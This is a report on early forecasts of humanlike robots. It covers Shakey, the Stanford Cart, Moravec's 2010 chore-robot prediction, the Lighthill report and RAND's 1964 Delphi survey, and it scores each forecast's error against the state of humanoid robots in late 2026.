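# Early forecasts of humanlike robots, from Shakey and Moravec to the DARPA challenges

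## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Forecasts of humanlike robots give dates by which machines will walk, drive, keep house or think as people do. Robot builders and the companies and governments that funded them have published such forecasts since the 1960s. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, predicted in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard. They would do "simple chores, such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage". The article cites the computer speeds of 2008, so the forecast looked only about two years ahead. Near the start, Moravec conceded that robotics had failed almost completely to live up to the predictions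 of the 1950s.

No robot that does this list of chores by itself went on sale in 2010, and none has since. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for a robot that could take a bag out of an indoor bin, close it and carry it to a bin outside. Their survey for the research institute Epoch AI, *Where Autonomy Works*, found machines that did parts of the job. But humanoid robots (machines of roughly human form, usually with a head, two arms and two legs) are no longer rare. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026.

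The main forecasts and machines fall in this order:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, publishes a survey of experts on future technology, automation included |
| 1966–1972 | The Stanford Research Institute develops Shakey, a mobile robot that plans its own actions |
| 1973 | Waseda University in Tokyo completes WABOT-1, a full-sized humanoid |
| 1979 | The Stanford Cart crosses a room full of chairs without a driver |
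| 1988 | Moravec publishes the book *Mind Children*, with forecasts of humanlike machines |
| 1995 | Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V crosses the United States, steering itself most of the way |
| 2000 | Honda presents the humanoid ASIMO |
| 2002 | iRobot puts the Roomba vacuum cleaner on sale |
| 2004–2007 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, holds three races for driverless vehicles |
| 2010 | Moravec's date for the chore robot passes |
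| 2015 | DARPA holds the finals of its Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots |
| 2026 | Makers ship over 22,000 humanoids in six months, by Counterpoint Research's count |

### Five things that people forecast

A forecast about robots may concern computing power, a laboratory demonstration, a product on sale, wide use or human-level ability, and these tend to arrive years apart. There is enough computing power when a fast enough processor exists at a price a robot's maker could pay. A laboratory demonstration means a machine has done the task, usually with its builders in the room. A product is on sale when a customer can pay for it and receive it, so a pre-order does not count. Wide use means large numbers of ordinary buyers. Human-level ability means the machine matches people across the full range of tasks, not just one.

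Moravec forecast a chore robot for 2010 with a processor of 20,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, his usual measure of computer speed). Some computers passed that speed before 2010. According to Scientific American, a few high-end desktops had already reached 50,000 MIPS, and a laptop at $1,099 managed about 10,000. The robot, however, had not become a product by 2010, and even a laboratory demonstration of taking out the garbage is still incomplete. In the videos that Rivière and Denain reviewed, Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, picked up a bag, opened an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, while a one-armed wheeled robot from Loki Robotics carried a bag out of a building by elevator. Neither robot took the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it.

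Moravec forecast one large machine that could run a different program for almost any simple chore, and the large sales of robot vacuums do not fulfill that forecast. The Roomba was already widely available when he wrote, and he dismissed it as "a simple beast" that moved at random and got stuck in clutter. A separate gadget for each chore is a different outcome, though arguably a more useful one so far.

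A product can follow a demonstration by decades. In October 1995 Navlab V drove itself for more than 95% of the way from Washington, D.C., to San Diego using a 25-MIPS laptop. Three decades later, paying passengers ride in driverless taxis. Even when a product is on sale, it may not be widely used. Moravec described factory robots, from the late 1980s onward, that navigated by walls, doorways and bar codes. They worked, and many customers were eager at first, but most lost interest when they learned that every change of route needed an expensive specialist.

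Computing power is such a poor guide to the rest partly because of Moravec's paradox, which is that calculation and formal reasoning are easier for computers than perception and movement, although people find the reverse. Moravec's explanation in Scientific American is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young, and hundreds of millions of years of selection made the brain a very good special-purpose machine for recognizing things and getting around. Arithmetic had no bearing on survival, and people do it awkwardly, by visualizing numbers as complex shapes. This takes minutes and hundreds of billions of neurons, when a few hundred neurons wired for the purpose could do it in milliseconds. A computer therefore needs very little hardware to beat any accountant at sums, but far more to match a small child at finding a sock under a bed. An observer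 who judges the difficulty of tasks by how hard they feel to a person will tend to mispredict the order in which machines become able to do them.

### How to score a forecast

A score has six entries: the exact claim, the date its author made it, the date it fell due, the outcome, the error in years and the direction of the error. The error is the year of the event minus the year forecast, so it is positive when the author was optimistic and forecast too early a date, and negative when the date was too late. A forecast for "by 2010" falls due at the end of 2010. If the event has not happened yet, the error is a minimum and grows by one every year.

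Three claims from Moravec's article then score as follows.

| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20,000-MIPS computer fit for a chore robot | 2008 | 2010 | A few desktops were already faster in 2008 | None |
| A person-sized robot that does simple chores | 2008 | 2010 | Not on sale | At least 16 years, too early |
| A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities | 2008 | 2040 | Not due | No score yet |

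The error is more informative when reported with the length of the forecast. Missing by sixteen years on a two-year forecast is much worse than missing by sixteen years on a forty-year one, and a list of errors alone would not show the difference.

A forecast that is not yet due gets no score unless the event happens early, which shows at once that the forecast date was too late. It may well be reasonable to trust the claim for 2040 less because the step planned for 2010 failed, but that is a judgement about the future and should not go into a tally of outcomes.

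Vague wording makes forecasts harder to score than open dates do. The 2010 claim appears twice in the article, first as something "we will see" and later with a "perhaps". The forecast for human-level machines takes three forms: they arrive by 2040 in the text, robots surpass human intelligence "well before 2050" in a later passage, and robot brains only start to rival ours by 2050 in the line under the title. The sensible course is to score the most specific dated statement in the author's own text, record any hedge beside it, and give both errors where two readings are equally fair. A forecast of something in "the not too distant future" cannot fail, so it earns no credit.

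A target is a date or quantity that a government or company sets itself to reach, whether or not it expects to. Ministries and firms set targets partly to attract money and effort. A missed target shows that the result fell short of the ambition, but it is weak evidence of what anyone believed. This report therefore scores targets as met or missed, separately from forecasts. The two can be hard to tell apart. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that the company would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and Electrek called the number both a prediction and a target in the same sentence. It counts as a forecast here because Musk stated what would happen. Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported by Fortune (2026), so the forecast's date was too early.

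Finally, people repeat the predictions that now look absurd or uncannily right, and forget the dull ones in between. In his article, Moravec recalls unnamed experts of the 1950s who thought that robots would be cleaning floors and mowing lawns "within a decade or two". That may be a fair account of the mood, but nobody can score the prediction without an author or an exact text. The best protection against this selection bias is to start with sources that recorded a full set of predictions in advance, such as a survey of experts or one author's whole timetable, and to look for people who expected slow progress. Even then, the record is biased towards those who liked making forecasts, because roboticists who thought the question was silly mostly left nothing to check.

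### Humanoid and household robots in late 2026

The outcome column needs a fixed point, so it uses the state of the art in late 2026. Humanoid robot shipments are growing very fast. Counterpoint Research counted 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than in the same months of 2025. Its third-quarter count, reported in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), was over 16,000, which brought the total since January above 38,000. Omdia put shipments for all of 2025 at a little over 13,000.

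The true count is less certain than these numbers suggest. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two counts besides Counterpoint's, 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese trade alliance for Chinese makers alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body giving a still higher figure, which would be 97% of the world total. The highest count is about twice the lowest. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain some of the gap, since Counterpoint's account of the humanoid maker Galbot includes a two-armed machine on wheels.

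Even the cautious counts already exceed one forecast. In June, Fortune reported that the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. Counterpoint's market shares imply that the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped about 19,000 in the first half and 13,600 in the third quarter, for a total of over 32,000 by the end of September. If shipments are a fair stand-in for sales, the forecast was too low, a small and recent case of pessimism in a field better known for optimism. Counterpoint's own projection of more than 50,000 for the year requires about 12,000 more in the final quarter and looks likely to be met.

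Most of these machines do not do the work that the old forecasts described. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data in the first half of 2026. About 19% served as guides and attendants, for example in unmanned pharmacies. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Less than 3% went to all other uses, including homes. IDC (2026), another market-research firm, had reported in April that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments, so the share of factory work seems to be rising.

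Humanoids do some real factory work, though the evidence comes largely from their makers. Rivière and Denain note that CATL, a Chinese battery company, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. According to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)*, the California company Figure has logged over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, or about 156 eight-hour shifts, and Agility Robotics has paying customers that include Toyota. Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing "useful work" in Tesla's factories. By October, Tesla had begun to produce its first production-quality units in Fremont, California, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the company's third-quarter update.

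A general-purpose household robot, one machine that can do many chores in an ordinary home, has reached trials and pre-orders. Rivière and Denain graded six household tasks on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. None had reached a pilot. Folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom were validated in the lab. Kitchen cleaning, plant watering and taking out the trash had significant limits in the lab, and cooking simple meals was still early research.

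Figure's results from September are newer and a good deal more impressive. The company tested its robots in 30 homes they had not encountered before, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, gives the success rate as 56%, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. An unfamiliar home is the hard case, so this is substantial progress. It is also some way from a product. Rivière and Denain put the threshold for a large consumer market at over 90% on laundry and cleaning, at a price of around $20,000. Moravec set a stiffer test, drawn from customers who sent robots back: six months of work before the first problem that needs downtime. A robot that does one task a day would need to succeed about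 99.6% of the time to have an even chance of passing. At 56%, it would have about an 18% chance of getting through three tasks in a row. (Both sums treat failures as independent, and many failures in a home would be harmless.)

Companies are nonetheless marketing robots for the home. 1X, a robot maker with a factory in Hayward, California, has taken pre-orders for its humanoid NEO at an early-access price of $20,000. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the company planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking $200 deposits on a two-legged home robot for delivery in 2028 or later.

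A company in Wuhan plans free trials of 100 humanoid robots in ordinary households. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported that the trials would start in the third quarter. A day earlier, however, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported that the first 100 robots were already being tested in households. The demonstration it described took place in a model apartment, where a breakfast of bread and reheated chicken was served in under eight minutes.

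It is hardest to establish how much of this the robots do autonomously, without a person controlling them, and how much is teleoperation, in which a person controls them from a distance. According to The Robot Report, NEO was to open doors, fetch items and switch off lights from the first day, and owners could book a 1X employee to steer it through chores it did not know. Notebookcheck pointed out that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics has offered a humanoid housekeeper at $30 an hour. A customer thought that it did a solid job, but De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, adds that a human operator was controlling it remotely. Moravec forecast an autonomous robot, so this service does not fulfil his forecast.

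Promotional videos are weak evidence for the same reason. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small website's check of ten videos from robot makers on October 28, found three labelled autonomous, all from Figure. One had a partial label, five had none, and one was not checked. An unlabelled video does not prove that someone was steering the robot, but it cannot show whether a forecast of an autonomous robot has come true.

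## Shakey, the Stanford Cart and the first robots with hands and eyes

A film of a robot doing a task, whether from 1969 or 2026, does not show how often the robot fails or how much its builders arranged beforehand. But the people who built the first computer-controlled robots described both in technical reports, so readers can check how strong the demonstrations were as evidence.

Shakey is the best documented of these machines. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), in Menlo Park, California, worked on it from 1966 to 1972 with money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA. According to the Computer History Museum, Shakey was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It had wheels and no arms, so it moved blocks by pushing them.

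### How Shakey planned a task

Shakey carried a television camera, an optical range-finder, a push bar and seven wire whiskers that registered contact. Its computer was far too big to ride on it, so pictures and readings went by radio to a machine in a nearby room, and commands for the motors came back the same way. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprinted SRI's description of a typical task, which was to block a doorway with a box. It ran in five steps:

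1. A person typed the command in English, and a program translated it into a formula of logic that would be true once the box stood in front of the door.
2. STRIPS, the planning program, took the current state of affairs from a model of about 170 logical statements. These gave the positions of walls, doors and boxes in feet, and recorded which rooms joined and which boxes Shakey could push.
3. STRIPS searched for a chain of actions that would make the formula true. Each action had a list of conditions it needed, a list of statements it would make false and a list it would make true. Blocking a door, for instance, needed a clear door and a pushable box in the same room as the robot. The chain here had five actions: go to a door, go through it, go to the next door, go through that, and push the box into place.
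4. STRIPS stored the plan with blanks in place of the particular rooms, doors and box, so that it could serve again.
5. PLANEX, the program in charge of execution, ran one action at a time and chose the next by checking what the model now allowed. Each action was itself a small program of turns, rolls and pictures.

The experimenters then put an extra box in front of the second door. A vision routine located the box in a camera picture and added it to the model. PLANEX filled in the blanks of the stored plan differently and sent the robot through another room, a detour nobody had programmed. When the next command was to clear the blocked door, STRIPS reused the first four actions of the earlier plan. SRI wrote this description as a script before the runs, but Nilsson adds that the team later carried out and filmed the experiments.

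SRI had simplified the rooms. The only objects were rectangular blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white, and neither they nor the floor tiles had markings. Evenly spaced fluorescent lights and pale walls almost eliminated shadows, and a dark moulding made the line between wall and floor visible to the camera. The team first used black paint for contrast, but the range-finder needed reflected light. Red was dark enough for the camera and bright enough for the range-finder. The robot's model listed only one room, the "mystery room", as a place where unknown objects might turn up.

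The team wrote that the main result of its work on vision was an appreciation of how complex the problem was, and that its first step towards a general ability was "very small indeed".

They were also frank about reliability. Charles Rosen, who led SRI's artificial intelligence group, described the first version of the robot in *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* in July 1970. In its hardest task, Shakey had to push a ramp up to a platform, drive up it and push a box off. Rosen (1970) reported that the robot "quite often fails" at this because the wheels slipped, the pushes were imperfect and the program's stored positions for the objects were slightly wrong. Shakey did not check whether one step had worked before starting the next, though the 1971 version added such checks. Rosen gave no success rate, but a caption by Moravec (1998) in *Shakey the robot* suggests it was low: on "a very good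 day" Shakey could carry out a plan over a period of hours.

### What SRI promised its sponsor

SRI's first proposal to the Defense Department was more careful than its reputation suggests. In *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*, Nilsson (1964) sorted tasks by difficulty. Machines already could, or soon would, do the easiest tasks, such as flying drone aircraft and roughly translating scientific Russian. Intermediate tasks included exploring the moon with unmanned vehicles, controlling a city's traffic and learning championship chess. The hardest included executive decisions, literary translation, poetry and new physical theories. SRI aimed at the intermediate tasks. It asked for three years to build a laboratory machine that behaved intelligently, and said it could not estimate how long the later phases, ending in a prototype, would take.

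The three-year target was about right, since work on the robot began in 1966 and the first complete system was running by the end of 1969. The proposal's ranking of tasks by difficulty looks less accurate today. Software now writes poetry and translates novels, but no robot reliably tidies an unfamiliar living room, a task the proposal doesn't mention.

A second proposal, from December 1965, did set a period for the long-range goal. Between 1970 and 1980, intelligent machines were to gather, process and transmit information in hostile surroundings. The history site Cyberneticzoo reproduces the proposal in *1967 – "Shakey"*. The project missed this target. Shakey gave its last public demonstration in the summer of 1973 and was then permanently retired, without having worked outside SRI's rooms.

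The ground rules that SRI set in 1966 help explain the gap. The team treated the engineering of limbs and delicate grasping as irrelevant to its purpose. It also decided against extensive research on vision, because existing methods were good enough for surroundings that would test a planning program. These choices were sensible for studying planning, but they set aside the hands and eyes, on which a household robot depends most, so progress on Shakey was weak evidence about when such a robot would arrive.

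Rosen nonetheless saw "no insuperable difficulties" in making the tasks complex enough for practical use, though he conceded that even simple ones took an inordinate amount of computation. He did not think practical use was close, and wrote that the state of the art would not support, for example, ordering a robot to explore the ground for a mile around a spacecraft. He expected people to start with full teleoperation and automate one subtask after another as the machines improved. 1X has a similar plan for its household robot NEO.

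### "Three to eight years"

Most people learned of Shakey from Life magazine, which published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) on 20 November 1970. The article described a robot that rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into one room after another, found the platform, fetched the ramp and pushed the block off without failing. SRI's own reports describe a robot that moved very slowly and often failed at this task. Darrach also wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and programs, could travel around the moon for months without a signal from Earth, although Rosen had ruled out a much smaller expedition four months earlier.

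The article is famous for a forecast that it attributed to Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of artificial intelligence. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine as generally intelligent as an average person. It would read Shakespeare, grease cars, joke, fight and "play office politics", and a few months later it would reach genius level. Darrach put the forecast to other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful and asked for 15 years instead.

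Minsky denied it and said Darrach had misquoted him. There is some reason to believe Minsky, since Darrach's account of the robot does not match its builders' reports, and Darrach gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky's other forecasts were optimistic too, but less extreme. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as predicting in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", and as admitting in 1982 that it was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken. A generation usually means 25 or 30 years. It is therefore fairer to attribute the forecast of three to eight years to *Life* than to Minsky.

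Herbert Simon's forecast is better documented, because he published it in his own book. Simon, an economist and computer scientist at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, and he did not limit this to desk work.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
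|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet | At least 41 years, too early |
| Life, attributed to Minsky, who denied it: a machine with average human intelligence that can also grease a car | 1970 | 1978 | Not yet | At least 48 years, too early |
| Life, unnamed researchers: the same machine | 1970 | 1985 | Not yet | At least 41 years, too early |
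| Darrach: a chess program will "probably master the masters" | 1970 | 1975 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | 22 years, too early |

How far off the forecasts of human-level machines were depends on whether physical work counts. Software can now discuss Shakespeare and tell a joke, so a reader who ignored the physical tasks, the car and the fight, could say that the predicted machine exists. Even then, the forecasts were decades too early. Chess, which has fixed rules and doesn't require hands or eyes, has the smallest error in the table.

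Of these forecasts, the researchers' estimate of 15 years is the weakest evidence of what the field believed, because Darrach did not say which researchers he asked or how many. The surveys of experts that began in 1964 are a better guide.

### Blocks, toys and a water pump

Other laboratories worked on the hands and eyes that SRI had put aside. Rosen listed large programmes at MIT, Stanford University and the University of Edinburgh. Most of them joined a television camera to a mechanical arm, so people called the work "hand-eye" research.

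MIT's most quoted plan is the Summer Vision Project of 1966. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, proposed that students spend the summer building a significant part of a visual system. The program was to divide a picture into objects and background, and eventually to name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The students did not produce such a program that summer. Software that could dependably name everyday things in ordinary photographs arrived only in the 2010s, more than forty years later. The project missed its target badly, but the plan was a work schedule for students, and it is probably unfair to treat it as the considered forecast of a whole field.

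The laboratories did much better with simple objects. By the end of 1970 an MIT system could look at a structure made of plain blocks and build a copy of it from spare ones. Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, picked the wooden parts of a toy car out of a heap and put the car together. An arm at Stanford used touch and vision to assemble an automobile water pump from parts that lay in roughly known places. The pump is the most impressive of these because it was a real product and factories paid people to do assembly work.

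The vision programs all relied on much the same fragile method. Moravec (2003) explains in *robotics* that they applied statistical formulas to find straight edges in the picture, joined the edges into the outlines of likely objects, and used the outlines to calculate how the arm's joints should bend. A shadow or a pattern on a surface added edges that belonged to no object, and an early error spoiled every later step. In the late 1970s researchers tried to fix this by adding programs that reasoned about the confusing parts of the image, but in Moravec's view they replaced simple failures with complicated ones.

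### The Lighthill report

By 1973 sponsors were questioning the purpose of robot research. Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, reviewed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded academic research. He thought automation for specific purposes and computer models of the brain were both worthwhile. He saw little merit in building general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the two, and judged that the results of this work had fallen far short of its promises.

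His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can take any of ten actions at each step, there are a hundred possible plans of two steps and ten billion of ten steps, and every new object adds actions to choose from. A planning method that works with a few blocks may therefore be useless in a kitchen, no matter how much faster the computer is. SRI's experience partly supports him. Rosen reported that the planning method in the first Shakey, which treated a plan as a theorem to be proved, generated such a large tree of possibilities that his group was looking for ways to prune it. STRIPS was partly an answer to this, and it worked, though the world it planned for had only seven rooms and a few boxes.

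John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, replied that Lighthill had left no place for the field's main business, the study of problem-solving independent of its applications and of how brains do it. Donald Michie, who led the work on Freddy, defended robots as instruments of basic research. Both replies are reasonable defences of the research, but they do little to support the forecasts, since a programme can be worth funding even if its forecasts are wrong by decades.

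Not all American researchers were hostile to the criticism. The chairman of SIGART, an association of computer scientists interested in artificial intelligence, wrote in the SIGART Newsletter that it was an excellent opportunity to examine the field, "though perhaps for the wrong reasons". British support for robotics shrank after the report. In the United States, the decline had started earlier. Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, dated a marked fall in research on laboratory robots to about 1971.

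### The Stanford Cart

Stanford's mechanical engineers built the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table, in the early 1960s to study how a driver on Earth might steer a rover on the moon. The artificial intelligence laboratory later took it over and tried to have a computer drive it outside a prepared room. An early program followed a white line on the road but lost it after about 15 metres, according to Cyberneticzoo's *1960 – Stanford Cart*.

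Hans Moravec, then a graduate student, wanted the Cart to find its way through ordinary clutter with a single television camera. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes how it worked. At each stop the camera slid along a track half a metre long and took nine pictures. One program picked out about 30 small patches of high contrast in the middle picture, and another searched for the same patches in the other eight. A near object shifts more from picture to picture than a distant one, so the computer could work out distances from the shifts. It marked every patch as an obstacle, planned a path that kept well clear of them, drove the Cart about a metre, and began again.

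The Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each metre. It relied on a large computer that the whole laboratory shared, and Moravec could get enough computer time only between two and six on some nights and on some weekend mornings. The program spent about a third of its running time getting usable pictures from a poor digitizer, the device that turned the television signal into numbers. It spent perhaps half of the rest on repetitive arithmetic over those numbers. Moravec thought that better equipment and tidier programs might make the Cart five times faster, but it would still have needed two or three minutes a metre. He later concluded that slow computers were holding back robots in general.

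The serious tests took place in 1979, in the last week before the laboratory moved to another building. Moravec completed three full runs of about 20 metres, two indoors and one outdoors, and abandoned two more indoor runs early because the program missed an obstacle. In the first full indoor run, the Cart steered round a chair, a cardboard tree and a large cardboard icosahedron (a solid with twenty faces), but after about 16 metres it reached a cluttered wall it could not get past. In the second, it was lining up with a narrow gap when its battery ran low. Accounts of the Cart often simplify these tests and describe it crossing a room full of chairs.

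The Cart did worse outdoors. The sun made some surfaces glaring and left others in deep shadow, and the Cart was so slow that the shadows moved up to half a metre between stops. The program tracked the edges of the shadows as if they were fixed objects, and its estimate of the Cart's position drifted until the program marked a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted it. The Cart then drove into the icosahedron, and he moved the obstacle out of the way by hand. He later found a correction that removed nearly all the position errors when he reran the program on the same pictures, but the new building had no room to try it on the Cart.

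Published figures for the distance disagree. The thesis reports runs of about 20 metres, at three to five metres an hour. Moravec's *Robots*, a set of slides from about twenty years later, says the Cart covered 30 metres in five hours, and the biographical note below the slides gives ten metres an hour, twice the top speed in the thesis. The thesis is the better source, because he wrote it within months of the runs. The battery also lasted five hours at most, so the Cart would have had to keep up at least its best pace throughout to cover 30 metres. The slides also describe the white-line program more favourably, saying it followed lines "quite reliably", while the thesis says it "worked occasionally". People tend to remember old machines as better than they were, so forecasts extrapolated from remembered performance start from the wrong baseline.

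In Moravec's experience, the program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard trees and rocks about half the time because they had no detail inside their outlines for it to track. Shakey, by contrast, could handle only clean, featureless solids. Moravec noted the irony and suggested combining the two methods. Each robot handled the surroundings its builders had in mind and did badly in the other's, even though both tasks could be described as crossing a room without hitting anything.

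### What a demonstration in a prepared room can support

A single success shows that a task is possible under the conditions of the test, and it is reasonable evidence about other places where those conditions can be reproduced, such as factories. Victor Scheinman, who had designed arms for Stanford's hand-eye research, later designed one for General Motors. From 1978 this arm, the PUMA, assembled parts such as dashboard panels and lights. Factories also used programs that recognized parts by their outlines, since a factory can control its lighting and choose which parts pass the camera. A 1973 forecast that robots would soon assemble small machines in factories would have been about right.

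People don't repaint their homes to suit robots, so a forecast about home robots needs a success rate over many attempts, as Figure now publishes for its trials in unfamiliar houses, and tests in which the builders remove the special lighting, plain floors and known objects one at a time. Shakey's builders had little of this evidence. The Cart's three runs provided some, and it was discouraging, because sunlight and white cardboard caused failures in a program that handled chairs well.

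Moravec made a modest forecast in his thesis. He thought the most likely early use of such methods was a Mars rover, since radio signals take too long for anyone to steer one from Earth. Robot servants and automatic cars would need inexpensive methods and computing power that did not yet exist, and would be "a while in coming". NASA landed its first Mars rover, Sojourner, in 1997, well before driverless taxis were available, and robot servants are still being tested. Moravec had the order right, but he gave no dates, so the forecast cannot be scored.

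## Surveys of experts since 1964

A survey can record who answered, what they were asked and how widely their answers varied, unlike *Life*'s report of what unnamed researchers thought. In 1964, two years before work on Shakey began, a RAND Corporation survey recorded all three for automation, and one of its questions was about robots as "household slaves".

### How a Delphi survey works

RAND's researchers wanted to combine the opinions of several experts without holding a meeting, where the loudest speaker may win and people dislike changing their minds in front of colleagues. They had already tried combining the tips of horse-racing experts, whose forecasts anyone could check within a day. They developed the Delphi survey, named after the Greek oracle. A group answers the same questions in several rounds and sees a summary of its answers between rounds, but members do not know who gave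 which answer. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) treats anonymity and feedback between rounds as the two essentials.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran the 1964 survey in four rounds, about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe roughly this procedure:

1. The members of a panel suggested developments that they thought possible within the next 50 years.
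2. They received the combined list and gave, for each development, the probability that it would arrive in each of several periods, or never. From these figures Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought the chance was 50%.
3. Gordon and Helmer told the panel where most of the answers lay, and asked anyone who disagreed to explain why.
4. They sent out the majority's view again, now with the minority's reasons, and asked for final dates.

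The result for each development was a median year and two quartiles. A quarter of the answers were earlier than the lower quartile and a quarter were later than the upper one.

This procedure pulls answers towards the majority. Only members with unusual dates have to justify them in writing or change them, and changing them is less work. Gordon and Helmer accepted that the feedback exerted mild social pressure, though they thought a meeting would exert more. They also conceded that they should have insisted more on hearing the minority's reasons. When they repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. On the automation panel it shrank to 73%, the smallest reduction of the four panels they compared.

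Agreement is useful if people are moving towards the truth. RAND tested this in 1968 and found that how far people changed their answers depended on how far they were from both the group's median and the true answer. The true answer presumably has this effect only if some people in the group have good grounds for their answers. In 1964 nobody had much basis for predicting when household robots would arrive, so the panel's agreement is weak evidence for its date. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND prepared for the US Air Force, Sackman (1974) argued more broadly that nobody had shown the method to be scientifically valid.

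### RAND's automation panel

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for six panels, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The group was mostly engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians, but it also included five writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke both took part. One respondent complained that expert opinion was being diluted by "a multitude of incompetent guessers".

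The automation panel's membership changed between rounds. Members returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The published participation rates imply that 26 people took part, of whom only four answered all four rounds and eleven answered just one. Some of the change in answers between rounds may therefore have come from new members rather than from existing members changing their minds.

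The panel took the prospect of robot servants seriously. Almost everyone on it thought automation would cause severe unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. The panel considered a law to protect household and service jobs from machines, but judged it undesirable, ineffective and unlikely to pass.

Gordon and Helmer listed the panel's 25 developments in order of median date. They gave exact figures for a machine that would pass an IQ test, with a median of 1990 and quartiles of 1984 and 2000. Robot services come between automatic decision-making by managers (median 1979) and the IQ machine, so their median lies between 1979 and 1990. Car autopilots come between the IQ machine and a direct link between brain and computer (median 2010).

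| Forecast | Made | Due (median) | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection, household work and sewer inspection | 1964 | 1979 to 1990 | Not yet for household work or refuse collection | At least 36 years, too early |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1964 | 1990 | Mid-2020s | About 35 years, too early |
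| Adaptive autopilots for cars | 1964 | 1990 to 2010 | Driverless taxis open to the public from 2020 | 10 to 30 years, too early |
| Automated highways, part of the same question | 1964 | 1990 to 2010 | Not yet | At least 16 years, too early |

The first forecast combines jobs that have turned out differently. Sewer inspectors use robots with cameras, although a person usually steers them. No robot does a household's chores the way a servant would. Counting a robot vacuum as a household slave seems too generous, because the panel was asked about household slaves in general and a vacuum does one chore. Counting it could date the event to the 2000s, which would roughly halve the error.

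The date for the IQ machine is also slightly uncertain. The panel's definition required only that the machine respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test, and it scored 155. ChatGPT could not yet process diagrams, but its successors can, so the mid-2020s is a reasonable date.

The panel also got the order wrong. It expected widespread robot services before a machine with a very high IQ, but such a machine now exists and robot services are still not widespread. Moravec's paradox describes this mistake, since the panel overestimated the difficulty of a test that people find hard and underestimated the difficulty of chores that people find easy.

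The convergence of opinion on the IQ question may partly reflect changes in the question itself. The second round asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the respondents answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the IQ test in the third round, and the median became 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they added the definition about printed questions, and the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000.

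Gordon and Helmer rightly gave this as an example of clearer wording producing agreement, but the forecast also became less accurate. The third-round range just included the mid-2020s, while the final range ended a quarter of a century too soon. It is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the new wording, social pressure or the four extra replies.

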